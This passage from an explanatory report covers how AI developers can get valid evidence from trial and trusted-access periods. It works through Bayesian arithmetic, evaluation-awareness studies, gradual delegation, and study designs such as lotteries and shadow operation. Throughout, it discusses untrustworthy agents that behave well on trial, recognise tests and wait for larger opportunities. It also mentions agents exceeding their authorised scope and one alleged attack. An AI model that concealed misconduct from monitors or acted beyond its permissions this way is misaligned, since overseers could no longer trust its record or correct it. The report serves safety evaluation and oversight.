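suspicion = 0.1s ÷ (0.1s + 0.9).

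An untrustworthy agent that always behaves well on trial has an s of 1, so the suspicion is still 10 per cent afterwards, however long the trial lasted. If it slips once in 1,000 tasks on average, its chance of completing 1,000 clean tasks is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, and the suspicion falls to

0.037 ÷ (0.037 + 0.9) = 3.9%.

The table gives the results for other slip rates.

| How often an untrustworthy agent slips on trial | Suspicion after 1,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to lower it to 1% |
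|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.001% | about 240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | about 2,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | about 24,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9% | about 240,000 |
| Never | 10% | No number is enough |

The value of the record therefore depends on how often an untrustworthy agent would slip while on trial. This rate is hard to estimate because the trial gives no direct information about it. A trustworthy agent would complete a thousand tasks cleanly, but so, probably, would an untrustworthy one that slips once in 100,000. To measure the rate, the developer would need trial records from agents it knew to be untrustworthy. Karnofsky favours training some systems to deceive their supervisors so that researchers can study them, but a system trained to deceive may slip more or less often than one that became deceptive by accident. An estimate would also go out of date if newer models were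 better at avoiding slips.

The confidence horizon from Bishop and colleagues does not solve this, because it relies on a constant failure rate. In the worst case, a faulty system never fails during the trial and is certain to cause an accident afterwards. A developer who was 90 per cent confident before the trial would still be 90 per cent confident after it, not 94 per cent as in the earlier example.

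A clean record can even increase suspicion. Trustworthy agents make honest mistakes, and an untrustworthy agent trying to win more autonomy may make fewer. Suppose a trustworthy agent slips once in 1,000 tasks and an untrustworthy one once in 2,000. The trustworthy agent then has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a slip, and the untrustworthy one has a 61 per cent chance. If a developer initially put the probability that an agent was untrustworthy at 10 per cent, a clean record over those tasks would raise it to about 15 per cent. Nobody knows whether real systems behave this way, but a developer should not assume that a clean record is reassuring.

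The suspicion may be easier to reduce before the trial begins. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky suggests building systems whose aims extend only a few hours ahead, so that they would have no reason to behave well now in the hope of gaining power next year. He also hopes researchers will learn to detect deception in a model's internal workings, but warns that developers who reject every model that looks unsafe inside might end up selecting those that only look safe, which is another form of selection bias.

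### Good conduct without a plan

A system can behave better on trial than afterwards without intending to deceive. One possible cause is that the developer kept training it until it passed. Suppose a developer puts an agent in 200 situations where it could delete someone else's files. It does so in 30 of them, or 15 per cent, and the developer trains it on all 200 until it makes no mistakes. The agent may have learned to leave other people's files alone, or only what to do in those 200 situations. If the training halves its failure rate in new situations, it will still delete files in about 7.5 per cent of them, despite its perfect test score.

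Training can also strengthen the wrong behaviour. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a developer who unknowingly rewards a model for lying may teach it to lie. But he thinks it is an open question how far such faults spread, since a model that cheats on its tasks will not necessarily try to take over the world when it gets the chance.

Another cause is habit. An agent might have learned to ask before each purchase because every office system it used in training displayed a spending limit. It may stop asking when it uses a system that displays no limit. This differs from a change in the difficulty of the work, since the purchases may be just as simple as before.

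A system's conduct can also change as its abilities grow. *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to Karnofsky from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that uncovers an inconvenient truth because it has become better at reasoning from hints. The system could not have worked out the truth earlier, and it was not waiting for its operators to look away.

The cause matters because it affects when the first failure is likely to happen. Bad habits and narrow training cause failures at more or less arbitrary times, often when little is at stake, so a developer that expands autonomy slowly has a fair chance of an early warning. A system that is deliberately waiting for an opportunity would fail when it had the most to gain, possibly without any warning.

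### Whether models recognise tests

A model can behave well specifically for a test only if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model reasoned in writing about being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over an experimental training run.

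*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed this up by examining a training run. According to a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the run was part of the training of OpenAI's o3, came before any safety training, and aimed to improve the model's abilities. Over some of this training, the model reasoned more about how its work would be graded or overseen, in games and tests of ability as well as in safety tests. The change therefore seems to come from learning to do tasks well rather than from anything peculiar to safety tests.

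Such reasoning is not proof of bad intentions. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, which questions some of the findings, quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's own view that the reasoning "does not in itself cause harm". They ran some further tests for misaligned behaviour and found none. They study this kind of reasoning because a model would need it to get round its monitors, and they say that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of safety tests on current models.

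A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its written mentions probably understates how often it recognises one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects several earlier counts. Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in scenarios designed to reveal scheming. Anthropic reported that its figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but they did not obviously behave as if they were unaware of them.

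Li and colleagues instead asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Because the wording of a question affects the answer, they started with 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best ones for each model, up to five. Their main measure is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5.

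The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model families, the newest model always scored highest. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models, which may well score higher.

Li and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these figures. Asking the question may suggest the idea to the model, and the model may not answer honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. In one experiment, the choice of model that wrote the transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and all the judges found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. If a model answers honestly, its score when prompted should be an upper limit on what it would recognise unprompted, while its unprompted remarks give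 a lower limit.

Recognition matters because it lowers the slip rate on which the value of a clean record depends. Suppose that an untrustworthy agent misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tasks that it takes to be unobserved and in none of the others. Then

slip rate on trial = 1% × share of trial tasks that it takes to be unobserved.

If the system recognises 75 per cent of the trial tasks as tests, 1,000 clean tasks lower a 10 per cent suspicion to 0.9 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, the suspicion falls to 3.9 per cent, and if it recognises 99 per cent, only to 9.1 per cent. A fairly small improvement in recognition can therefore make a clean record much weaker evidence. The scores from Li and colleagues can't be put directly into this formula, because they measure how well a model ranks transcripts, not what share of tests it would act on.

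An agent that often mistakes real work for a test would behave well in some of that work too. Karnofsky says this could be useful if developers audit enough real tasks that the agent could be caught at any time. But auditing would not solve the King Lear problem, because a system that had actually gained control would have no reason to fear an audit.

Trusted-access periods use real work, unlike laboratory tests, so a model that looks for signs of an artificial exercise should find few. But the model may still behave differently under supervision if it can tell that a person has to approve the result. Approval prompts, restricted tools and written instructions may reveal that it is supervised, and their removal on the day of the promotion may reveal that supervision has been relaxed. Studies of whether models can tell tests from real use do not measure how well they can tell supervised work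 from unsupervised work, which matters more for a staged scheme.

There is some evidence that recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' behavior in safety tests by strengthening or weakening the internal signals connected with test awareness. These experiments do not show that the models had a plan for what to do later.

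Trying to make tests more convincing can introduce selection bias. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute examined whether models working as research assistants would sabotage safety research. Another model ran each test and could rewind the conversation, which it often did when the assistant refused a request or showed that it had recognised the test. One test could have several endings, so the institute had to decide how to combine them. If it had counted only the endings in which the assistant showed no sign of recognising the test, it would have measured a selected set of conversations.

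During tests in 2026, some agents acted outside their authorised scope. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) recommends treating undesired conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models' outputs also describe real use as a simulation. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the evidence from good results much more than the evidence from bad ones. A model may behave well because it detects the test, but a developer cannot safely assume that a model that misbehaved in a test would have behaved better in real use.

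### Passing work to AI by degrees

Some researchers think people will eventually have to let AI systems do work that nobody can check in detail, including research on how to make later systems safe, and hope to get there gradually. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research*, proposes starting with questions people can grade. Graders would reward an agent for changing its mind when the evidence warrants it and for pointing out what it doesn't know. They would choose topics they had no strong opinions about, such as the effect of student loans on university enrolment, so that agents did not just learn to agree with them. Developers could then check whether agents trained only on older material made good forecasts or rediscovered recent results.

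The agents would later move to harder questions that people could not grade. Clymer expects them to watch one another for signs of worsening conduct and correct it. He says none of this works if the agents are faking good conduct from the start.

Commenters on Clymer's post objected that the worst research is subtly wrong rather than obviously bad, and takes a long time to tell from good work. They also objected that an agent would know which questions people could grade unless developers withheld a great deal of knowledge from it, which could cripple it as a researcher. An agent that can tell which questions are gradable knows when it is on trial. Clymer answered the more general worry about imperfect agents by comparing them with people, who have mixed motives and still build institutions that correct many of their mistakes. His critic replied that people have long experience of how other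 people go wrong and almost none of how AI systems do.

Clymer has also argued that expanding autonomy in small steps keeps each new setting close to the last. An agent that has proved itself on three-month projects could help build and check one for six-month projects, which could do the same for year-long ones. No one would ever have to trust an agent with work very different from what it had done before. Small errors also need not accumulate if the agents notice and fix them at each step.

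This approach works well against habits that fail in unfamiliar settings, provided the repairs work. If each of ten steps had a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that went unrepaired, the chance of at least one such fault would be 18 per cent. The approach works less well against the King Lear problem, because an agent waiting for a large enough opportunity can pass ten small steps as easily as one big one. Clymer accepts that preventing this at the outset is the main problem for people to solve. Training may not be enough, because punishing an agent for visible scheming may only teach it to hide the scheming.

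Small steps help against agents that would not wait for a bigger opportunity. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its agent would steal $10,000 at the first opportunity, and a 5 per cent chance that it would wait for $10 million. If the agent handles $10,000 unsupervised and takes nothing, the first possibility is ruled out, and the total chance that the agent would steal falls from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent (5 ÷ 95). The remaining risk is entirely of the $10 million theft.

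Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes partial from full delegation in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. With partial delegation, people might rely on AI for some kinds of work while keeping control of the rest. With full delegation, they would rely on it for everything and could no longer contain it if it turned out to have aims of its own. Greenblatt would delegate to systems only just capable enough for the job, because he expects them to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee than stronger ones. If these systems were good enough, they would make their successors more trustworthy, and the process would sustain itself.

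Greenblatt puts the chance that well-prepared systems would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90 per cent, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers. But the essay mostly assumes that scheming and models that behave differently in tests have already been dealt with, which he says is a large part of the difficulty. A developer using his figure would have to account for that part too. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the first systems were only waiting to misbehave, a 90 per cent chance of success otherwise would fall to 81 per cent. Greenblatt is also unsure how the self-sustaining process would work. He is writing mainly about people who are in a hurry, and would much prefer them to have more time.

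A commenter on Clymer's post noted that AI can speed up safety research a great deal without anyone fully deferring to it. A developer that stopped at partial delegation might therefore get many of the benefits and still be able to withdraw permissions. The objection is that competition would make this hard to sustain. Greenblatt expects keeping people in charge of more and more decisions to become too slow as AI improves.

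Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system only where a failure would be tolerable, but they need it to behave well where a failure would be catastrophic. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* puts the same point more bleakly, arguing that failure on the first really dangerous try is fatal. Carlsmith does not think the task is hopeless. He is quite confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one, and engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt.

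He plans to deal with faked good conduct separately, by methods such as examining a model's internal workings, and then to study how conduct changes between settings where mistakes are tolerable. Researchers can run far more experiments on a model than psychologists can on a person, and much faster. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he adds that a system needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one.

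The plan depends heavily on its first part. If a model is deliberately misleading the researchers, they will learn only how it behaves when it is trying to pass. Carlsmith concedes this, and also that a system with long-term aims might look for harmful strategies that its principles happen not to forbid. More capable systems can also do damage in more situations, which leaves fewer where researchers can test them safely.

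Carlsmith would therefore like developers to avoid giving a system new opportunities and new abilities at the same time. He compares this to trusting someone you know well with an important job, but not on the day they take a mind-altering drug.

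## How to design a trusted period that yields valid evidence

A developer can avoid some of these errors by deciding, before the trusted period starts, whom to admit, what to count and what result would justify the next step. Correcting the record afterwards is harder because it requires assumptions about people the developer never admitted. No single design supports all five premises behind the argument from a good record, so the choice of design depends on which premise is most in doubt.

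### A lottery among eligible applicants

When a programme has more eligible applicants than places, the developer can choose among them by lottery. Suppose 10,000 applicants pass every check and there is room for 2,000. Apart from chance differences, the 2,000 chosen will resemble the other 8,000 even in traits that nobody recorded, so their misuse rate is a fair estimate for all 10,000. The lottery protects the third premise, that those in the record resemble those who come next, as long as the next stage keeps the same checks. The estimate does not apply to applicants who failed those checks.

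The developer can also use a lottery to compare two levels of access. It could give half the winners a model with strict filters and the other half one with looser filters. If misuse is clearly higher in the second group, the looser filters are the likely reason.

Companies have already randomised access to AI tools to measure productivity. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes field experiments with 4,867 software developers at companies including Microsoft and Accenture. Using an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26.08 per cent on average, though results differed considerably between the experiments. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. A firm that had tried the assistant only on its senior staff would have underestimated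 the benefit to junior developers. In another randomised study, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19 per cent, yet the developers believed they had worked faster. This is a good reason not to rely on members' own impressions.

The main drawback of a lottery is that the developer can't choose whom to help first. A lottery for Project Glasswing might have left out the maker of a major operating system. The developer could reserve places for the most important organisations and draw the rest by lot, but it should then report the two groups separately.

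A lottery would be unethical if the developer had room for everyone and turned away hospitals that urgently needed the tool, or if it included people the developer believed to be dangerous. A lottery would also be of little use in a programme as small as OpenAI's preview, with about 20 partners. Even if one in ten eligible applicants were dishonest, there would be a 12 per cent chance that a draw of 20 included none of them.

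### Admitting groups in random order

A developer that intends to admit everyone eventually can still randomise the order of admission. In a stepped-wedge design, groups enter one after another in random order until all have entered. At each date, researchers can compare the groups already admitted with those still waiting.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) used this design in Norway to test the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which a surgical team confirms aloud at set moments in an operation. They introduced it in random order to five surgical specialties at two hospitals. Complications followed 19.9 per cent of 2,212 operations without the checklist and 11.5 per cent of 2,263 operations with it. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent overall, but deaths were rarer than complications, and the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for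 the fall.

Project Glasswing also grew in steps, but Anthropic has not described the order as random. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reports that the company planned to prioritise critical infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers as it expanded further. Suppose it had instead admitted the 150 organisations of the June expansion in five random groups of 30, a month apart. The first 30 would have been a random sample of the 150, so their conduct would have been evidence about the other 120. Researchers could also have compared successful attacks on members with attacks on those still waiting. If criminals had become more active in August, both groups would have been affected, so the comparison would have accounted for the change. The design therefore protects the third premise and part of the fourth, that conditions stay alike. Researchers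 could not use it to compare misuse of the model, because the waiting groups would not have had access.

This design delays access for later groups, which can make it unethical. A water company in the last group would have lost four months of its short head start over attackers. The design also cannot guide decisions about whether to expand access if each group enters on schedule before anyone has examined what the previous group did.

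### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

If a developer scores applicants and admits everyone with at least 70 points, those with 69 and those with 70 should be very similar. A sudden difference in their later outcomes is therefore probably due to the permission. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2009) compares Americans just under and just over the legal drinking age of 21. The two groups differ very little, except that the older one may buy alcohol. At the cut-off, the number of days on which people drank rose by 21 per cent and the death rate rose by 9 per cent, mainly because of external causes such as car crashes. Few people die at that age, so the study needed national death records to detect the change.

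The design is limited for access programmes because an applicant who scores 69 never gets the restricted model, so the developer cannot observe whether he would have misused it. A cut-off works better between two stages that both produce a record. Suppose a company lets coding agents work without approval if they score at least 90 on a test, and reviewers audit the same share of every agent's finished work. If 3 per cent of changes by agents just above the cut-off contain serious faults, compared with 1 per cent just below it, removing approval has probably raised the rate of serious faults by about two percentage points. This helps with the fourth premise by measuring the effect of a change in supervision. The effect could be quite different for agents far from the cut-off.

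A cut-off takes little extra work when a company already uses one, and it raises few ethical objections because nobody loses a place to chance. But only applicants who score near the cut-off are informative, so the company needs many of them. The comparison fails if reviewers raise applicants they like from 69 to a cut-off of 70, or if applicants learn how to gain the last point.

### Admitting uncertain cases in order to learn

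A developer could also admit a few applicants it is less sure about and watch them more closely. For example, it might admit, at random, one in 20 of the independent researchers who pass the identity checks but work from home. This restores the overlap that the third premise requires, because the record then includes every kind of applicant the next stage might admit. If staff instead hand-pick the most reassuring researchers, the record will again be unrepresentative.

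*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) calculates when it is worth continuing to accept applicants to learn from them. In this model, all applicants look alike to the decision-maker. A success brings a reward of 1 − c, a failure brings −c, and a rejection brings 0. A decision-maker who knew the success rate p would accept whenever p was greater than c. When p is unknown, each acceptance has an additional benefit, because its outcome improves later decisions.

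If future rewards count for less than present ones, the best policy is to accept applicants while their estimated success rate stays above a threshold, and to stop for good once it falls below. The threshold starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate, so early applicants face a more lenient rule than later ones.

Wei (2021) shows in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* that if future rewards count fully and the programme has no end, the best policies always leave some chance of acceptance, however bad the record looks. This is because any short-term loss is small compared with the benefit of eventually knowing the true rate. Wei does not establish how large the chance should be. Wei also recommends a separate policy for each recognisable type of applicant, so that, for example, a bad record among companies would not end a developer's trial of individual researchers.

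A hypothetical example shows why learning can be worth an initial loss. Suppose each honest user brings a benefit of 1 and each misuser does damage of 99, which corresponds to c = 0.99. The developer thinks the misuse rate in a new class of applicants is equally likely to be 0.5 per cent or 2 per cent. Each admission brings an average gain of 0.5 at the lower rate and an average loss of 1 at the higher rate. The expected result is a loss of 0.25, so a developer that considered only the next applicant would admit nobody.

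Suppose it admits 1,000 of them anyway, at an expected loss of 250. It should see about five misusers in the first case and about 20 in the second. If it continues only if it sees ten or fewer misusers, it will seldom choose wrongly. With another 100,000 applicants to come, the expected gain is about 24,000 after allowing for the initial loss and occasional wrong choices.

The calculation depends on Wei's assumption that no failure causes more than c in damage. If one user could help start an epidemic, no number of honest users would make up for it. A developer should therefore experiment this way only where other safeguards limit what a member can do. It would also be unethical to expose the public to serious risk merely to improve an admission rule. The model also assumes that the decision-maker learns each outcome before making the next decision, but the theft of a software flaw may not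 be discovered until a year later.

Wei acknowledges that a policy that grows stricter over time is unfair to later applicants, and that people may object to leaving consequential decisions to chance. Keeping a fixed share of places open for the whole period would reduce the unfairness to later applicants.

Closer monitoring complicates the evidence because it can both deter misuse and detect more of it. The developer can account for this by monitoring a random sample of ordinary members just as closely, but members may resent the monitoring. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) reported anger among users after OpenAI told them it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and strengthen safeguards against misuse. OpenAI then said members could still opt out of having their data used for training.

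### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, an agent proposes actions that nobody carries out, while a person or an older system does the job. The company can then see the agent's errors before anyone has corrected them, and none of them reaches a customer. Seeing the uncorrected errors helps to separate the agent's performance from its supervisors', which protects the fourth premise. The company can also include cases it would never entrust to a new agent.

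Suppose an agent and a clerk each decide the same 1,000 insurance claims and agree on 950. Reviewers examine the other 50 without knowing who gave which answer, and find the agent wrong on 20, the clerk wrong on 15, and both answers acceptable on 15. The agent's error rate is therefore at least 2 per cent, and higher if the agent and the clerk made the same mistake on any of the 950, so the reviewers should check a sample of those too.

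The drawback of this method is that someone still has to do all the work and then compare the answers. The method is also less informative on long tasks. If an agent would make the same choice as the clerk at 95 per cent of steps, it would match the clerk throughout a ten-step task only about 60 per cent of the time. Once their choices differ, the clerk's work no longer shows what the agent would have faced next.

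Shadow operation is usually the safest of these designs, but staff need a rule for emergencies. If an agent noticed a fatal drug interaction, it would be unethical to ignore the warning because the trial prohibited acting on the agent's proposals. Staff cannot use shadow operation to learn whether customers would misuse a model. It also does not protect the fifth premise, because an agent may detect that its proposals have no effect. Continuing unannounced checks after a promotion would help a little, since the agent could not tell exactly when the trial had ended.

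Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, recommend a similar sequence for agents that control robots or laboratory equipment. Developers would first test the agents on recorded or simulated data, then on real equipment with harmless materials, and then on limited procedures under expert supervision, with stopping conditions fixed in advance. They would then deliberately introduce faults, such as conflicting sensor readings, before letting the agents run unattended for longer.

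### How many users a comparison needs

Even a perfect lottery needs enough users to reveal the harm in question, as the second premise requires. Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of its safeguards and wants to tell a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The standard formula for the number of users in each arm is

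n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, this is

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000.

The developer therefore needs about 470,000 users in all. The number grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer.

| Rates to tell apart | Users needed in each arm |
|---|---|
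| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |
| 1 in a million and 2 in a million | about 23.5 million |

Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer users. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 10 in 10,000 takes about 10,650 users in each arm. But the formula assumes that users behave independently, and colleagues at one company share managers, rules and habits. If the developer assigns whole companies of 50 users each, and the correlation between colleagues is 0.02, it needs about twice as many users.

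Current trusted-access programmes are far too small for a randomised test of misuse rates. If the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing had been randomly split into two equal groups, the comparison could have reliably distinguished a misuse rate of 5 per cent from one of about 17 per cent, but could not have reliably detected a much smaller difference.

Detecting a doubling in the rate of any rare harm requires about 24 cases in one arm and 47 in the other. A developer could perhaps tolerate 71 people breaking a rule about sharing accounts, but it could not ethically wait for 71 attacks on hospitals, so it needs other evidence for rare and severe harms.

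### Whether near misses predict harm

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent trying to delete a customer's database and being blocked because it lacks permission. Near misses are more common than harms, so a much smaller trial can measure them. If the near-miss rate is 1 per cent under one set of safeguards and 2 per cent under another, about 2,300 users in each arm are enough to detect the difference.

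Near misses predict harm well if they have the same causes as actual harm and differ only in luck or in whether the last safeguard worked. Driving research offers some support. In an American study that put cameras and sensors in 100 cars, researchers recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) found that the frequencies of crashes and near crashes were strongly related, and saw no evidence that their causes differed. Estimates based on near crashes tended to understate how much a given factor raised the risk of a crash, but including near crashes made small studies more informative.

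Counting the wrong events can make a dangerous system look safe. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistaken falling personal injury rates at its American refineries for a sign that the plants themselves were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, if fewer agents send badly worded emails, that is no evidence that fewer will try to escape a sandbox.

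A possible example from AI is a lawsuit in which California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before they attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If this is true, OpenAI had reason to examine those incidents closely. But the case attracted attention because an attack followed. To learn how well such incidents predict attacks, researchers would also need to know how many models had similar incidents and never attacked anyone.

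A developer can combine near-miss counts with direct tests of its safeguards:

rate of harm = rate of dangerous attempts × share of attempts that get past the last safeguard.

Suppose agents attempt something dangerous in 1 per cent of tasks. Staff then stage 3,000 such attempts in a sealed environment, and the last safeguard stops them all. By the rule of three, at most about 0.1 per cent would get through, so harm would occur in at most about 1 in 100,000 tasks. Measuring a rate that low directly would take about 300,000 tasks without an accident. As with planted errors, the staged attempts must be as hard to stop as real ones, and the estimate becomes invalid if the next stage removes the safeguard.

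### What AI developers have disclosed

No AI developer appears to have admitted users to a restricted model at random to measure misuse, or to have published all the figures outsiders would need to calculate a misuse rate. AI developers do know how to run randomised experiments, and have used them to measure how fast programmers work. Researchers at Microsoft and GitHub, which make the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, helped run a controlled experiment on it. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports that programmers with the assistant finished a set task 55.8 per cent faster than those without it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) mentions a randomised trial of three AI features with 96 Google developers.

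OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a month in work with its security models. But tokens are a poor measure of exposure, because 300 billion could mean 300,000 tasks at a million tokens each or 30,000 tasks at ten million each. The announcement also reports confirmed software flaws, but gives no count of requests that broke the rules.

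Anthropic's public ledger of flaws includes unflattering entries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals among 37,966 findings. A similar ledger could list suspicious requests, suspended accounts and confirmed violations without naming anyone.

Developers have been vaguer about their gates. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards", which is a sensible principle but sets no threshold.

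### What a programme should publish

Zhu and Cai propose that developers count the tasks that agents attempt, decline, pass to a person or abandon, and the tasks that people correct or reverse. They also want developers to report how severe the failures were and how much human work was involved. For a trusted period, a developer should publish at least the eligibility rules, the applicants refused, the exposure, the failures, the interventions, the model versions, and the gate it fixed in advance.

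Suppose a company called Alder offers defenders an agent, Tern, that finds and repairs software flaws. Before launch, Alder announces a three-month trial followed by two separate decisions. It will admit the remaining eligible applicants if the 95 per cent upper limit on the misuse rate, corrected for cases its monitoring misses, is below 0.2 per cent. It will let Tern change live systems without approval if the newest version makes serious errors in fewer than 0.2 per cent of its proposed changes.

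Of 12,000 applicants, Alder refuses 1,500 and reserves 500 places for operators of critical infrastructure, whom it reports on separately. It holds a lottery among the other 10,000 for 4,000 places. At the end of the trial, it publishes these figures for the lottery winners.

| Item | What Alder publishes |
|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Proof of identity, permission to test the systems involved, and a secure account |
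| Applicants refused | 900 without proof of identity, 400 without permission, 200 without a secure account |
| Exposure | 4,000 winners, of whom 3,700 used Tern; 20,000 proposed changes to live systems |
| Failures | Two confirmed misusers, neither of whom did grave damage; 20 harmful changes that reached live systems |
| Interventions | 180 harmful changes stopped by approvers; 11 accounts suspended, nine of them wrongly |
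| Model versions | Tern 2.0 made 150 serious errors in 13,000 proposed changes; Tern 2.1 made 50 in 7,000 |
| Gate | The two limits of 0.2 per cent and the date of the decision, all announced before launch |

Alder also staged 500 violations, and its monitoring caught 450 of them, or 90 per cent. Two confirmed misusers among 4,000 winners give an upper limit of 0.16 per cent on the misuse rate, which rises to 0.17 per cent when divided by 0.9 to account for missed violations. That is low enough to open the access gate. Because Alder drew the winners by lot, the 6,000 eligible applicants still waiting should behave much like them. Alder should expect about three misusers among them over the next three months, or perhaps ten if the first group was unusually well behaved.

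The record is much less reassuring about grave damage. None of the 4,000 winners caused any, but by the rule of three, up to four or five of the next 6,000 people still might. Alder therefore keeps its blocks on the most destructive actions and continues to test them.

Tern 2.1 made serious errors in 0.7 per cent of its proposed changes, more than three times the limit for autonomy, so people must keep approving its changes. If Alder had published only the 20 harmful changes that got through, Tern would have appeared to pass, with a failure rate of just 0.1 per cent. Combining results from both versions would also have misled readers, because the older version made errors more often.

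The 1,500 refused applicants stay out because the trial produced no evidence about them. Alder randomly selects 20 of the 200 who lacked only a secure account and lets them use Tern on computers that Alder controls. It announces in advance how long this second trial will last and what result would lead it to admit the rest.
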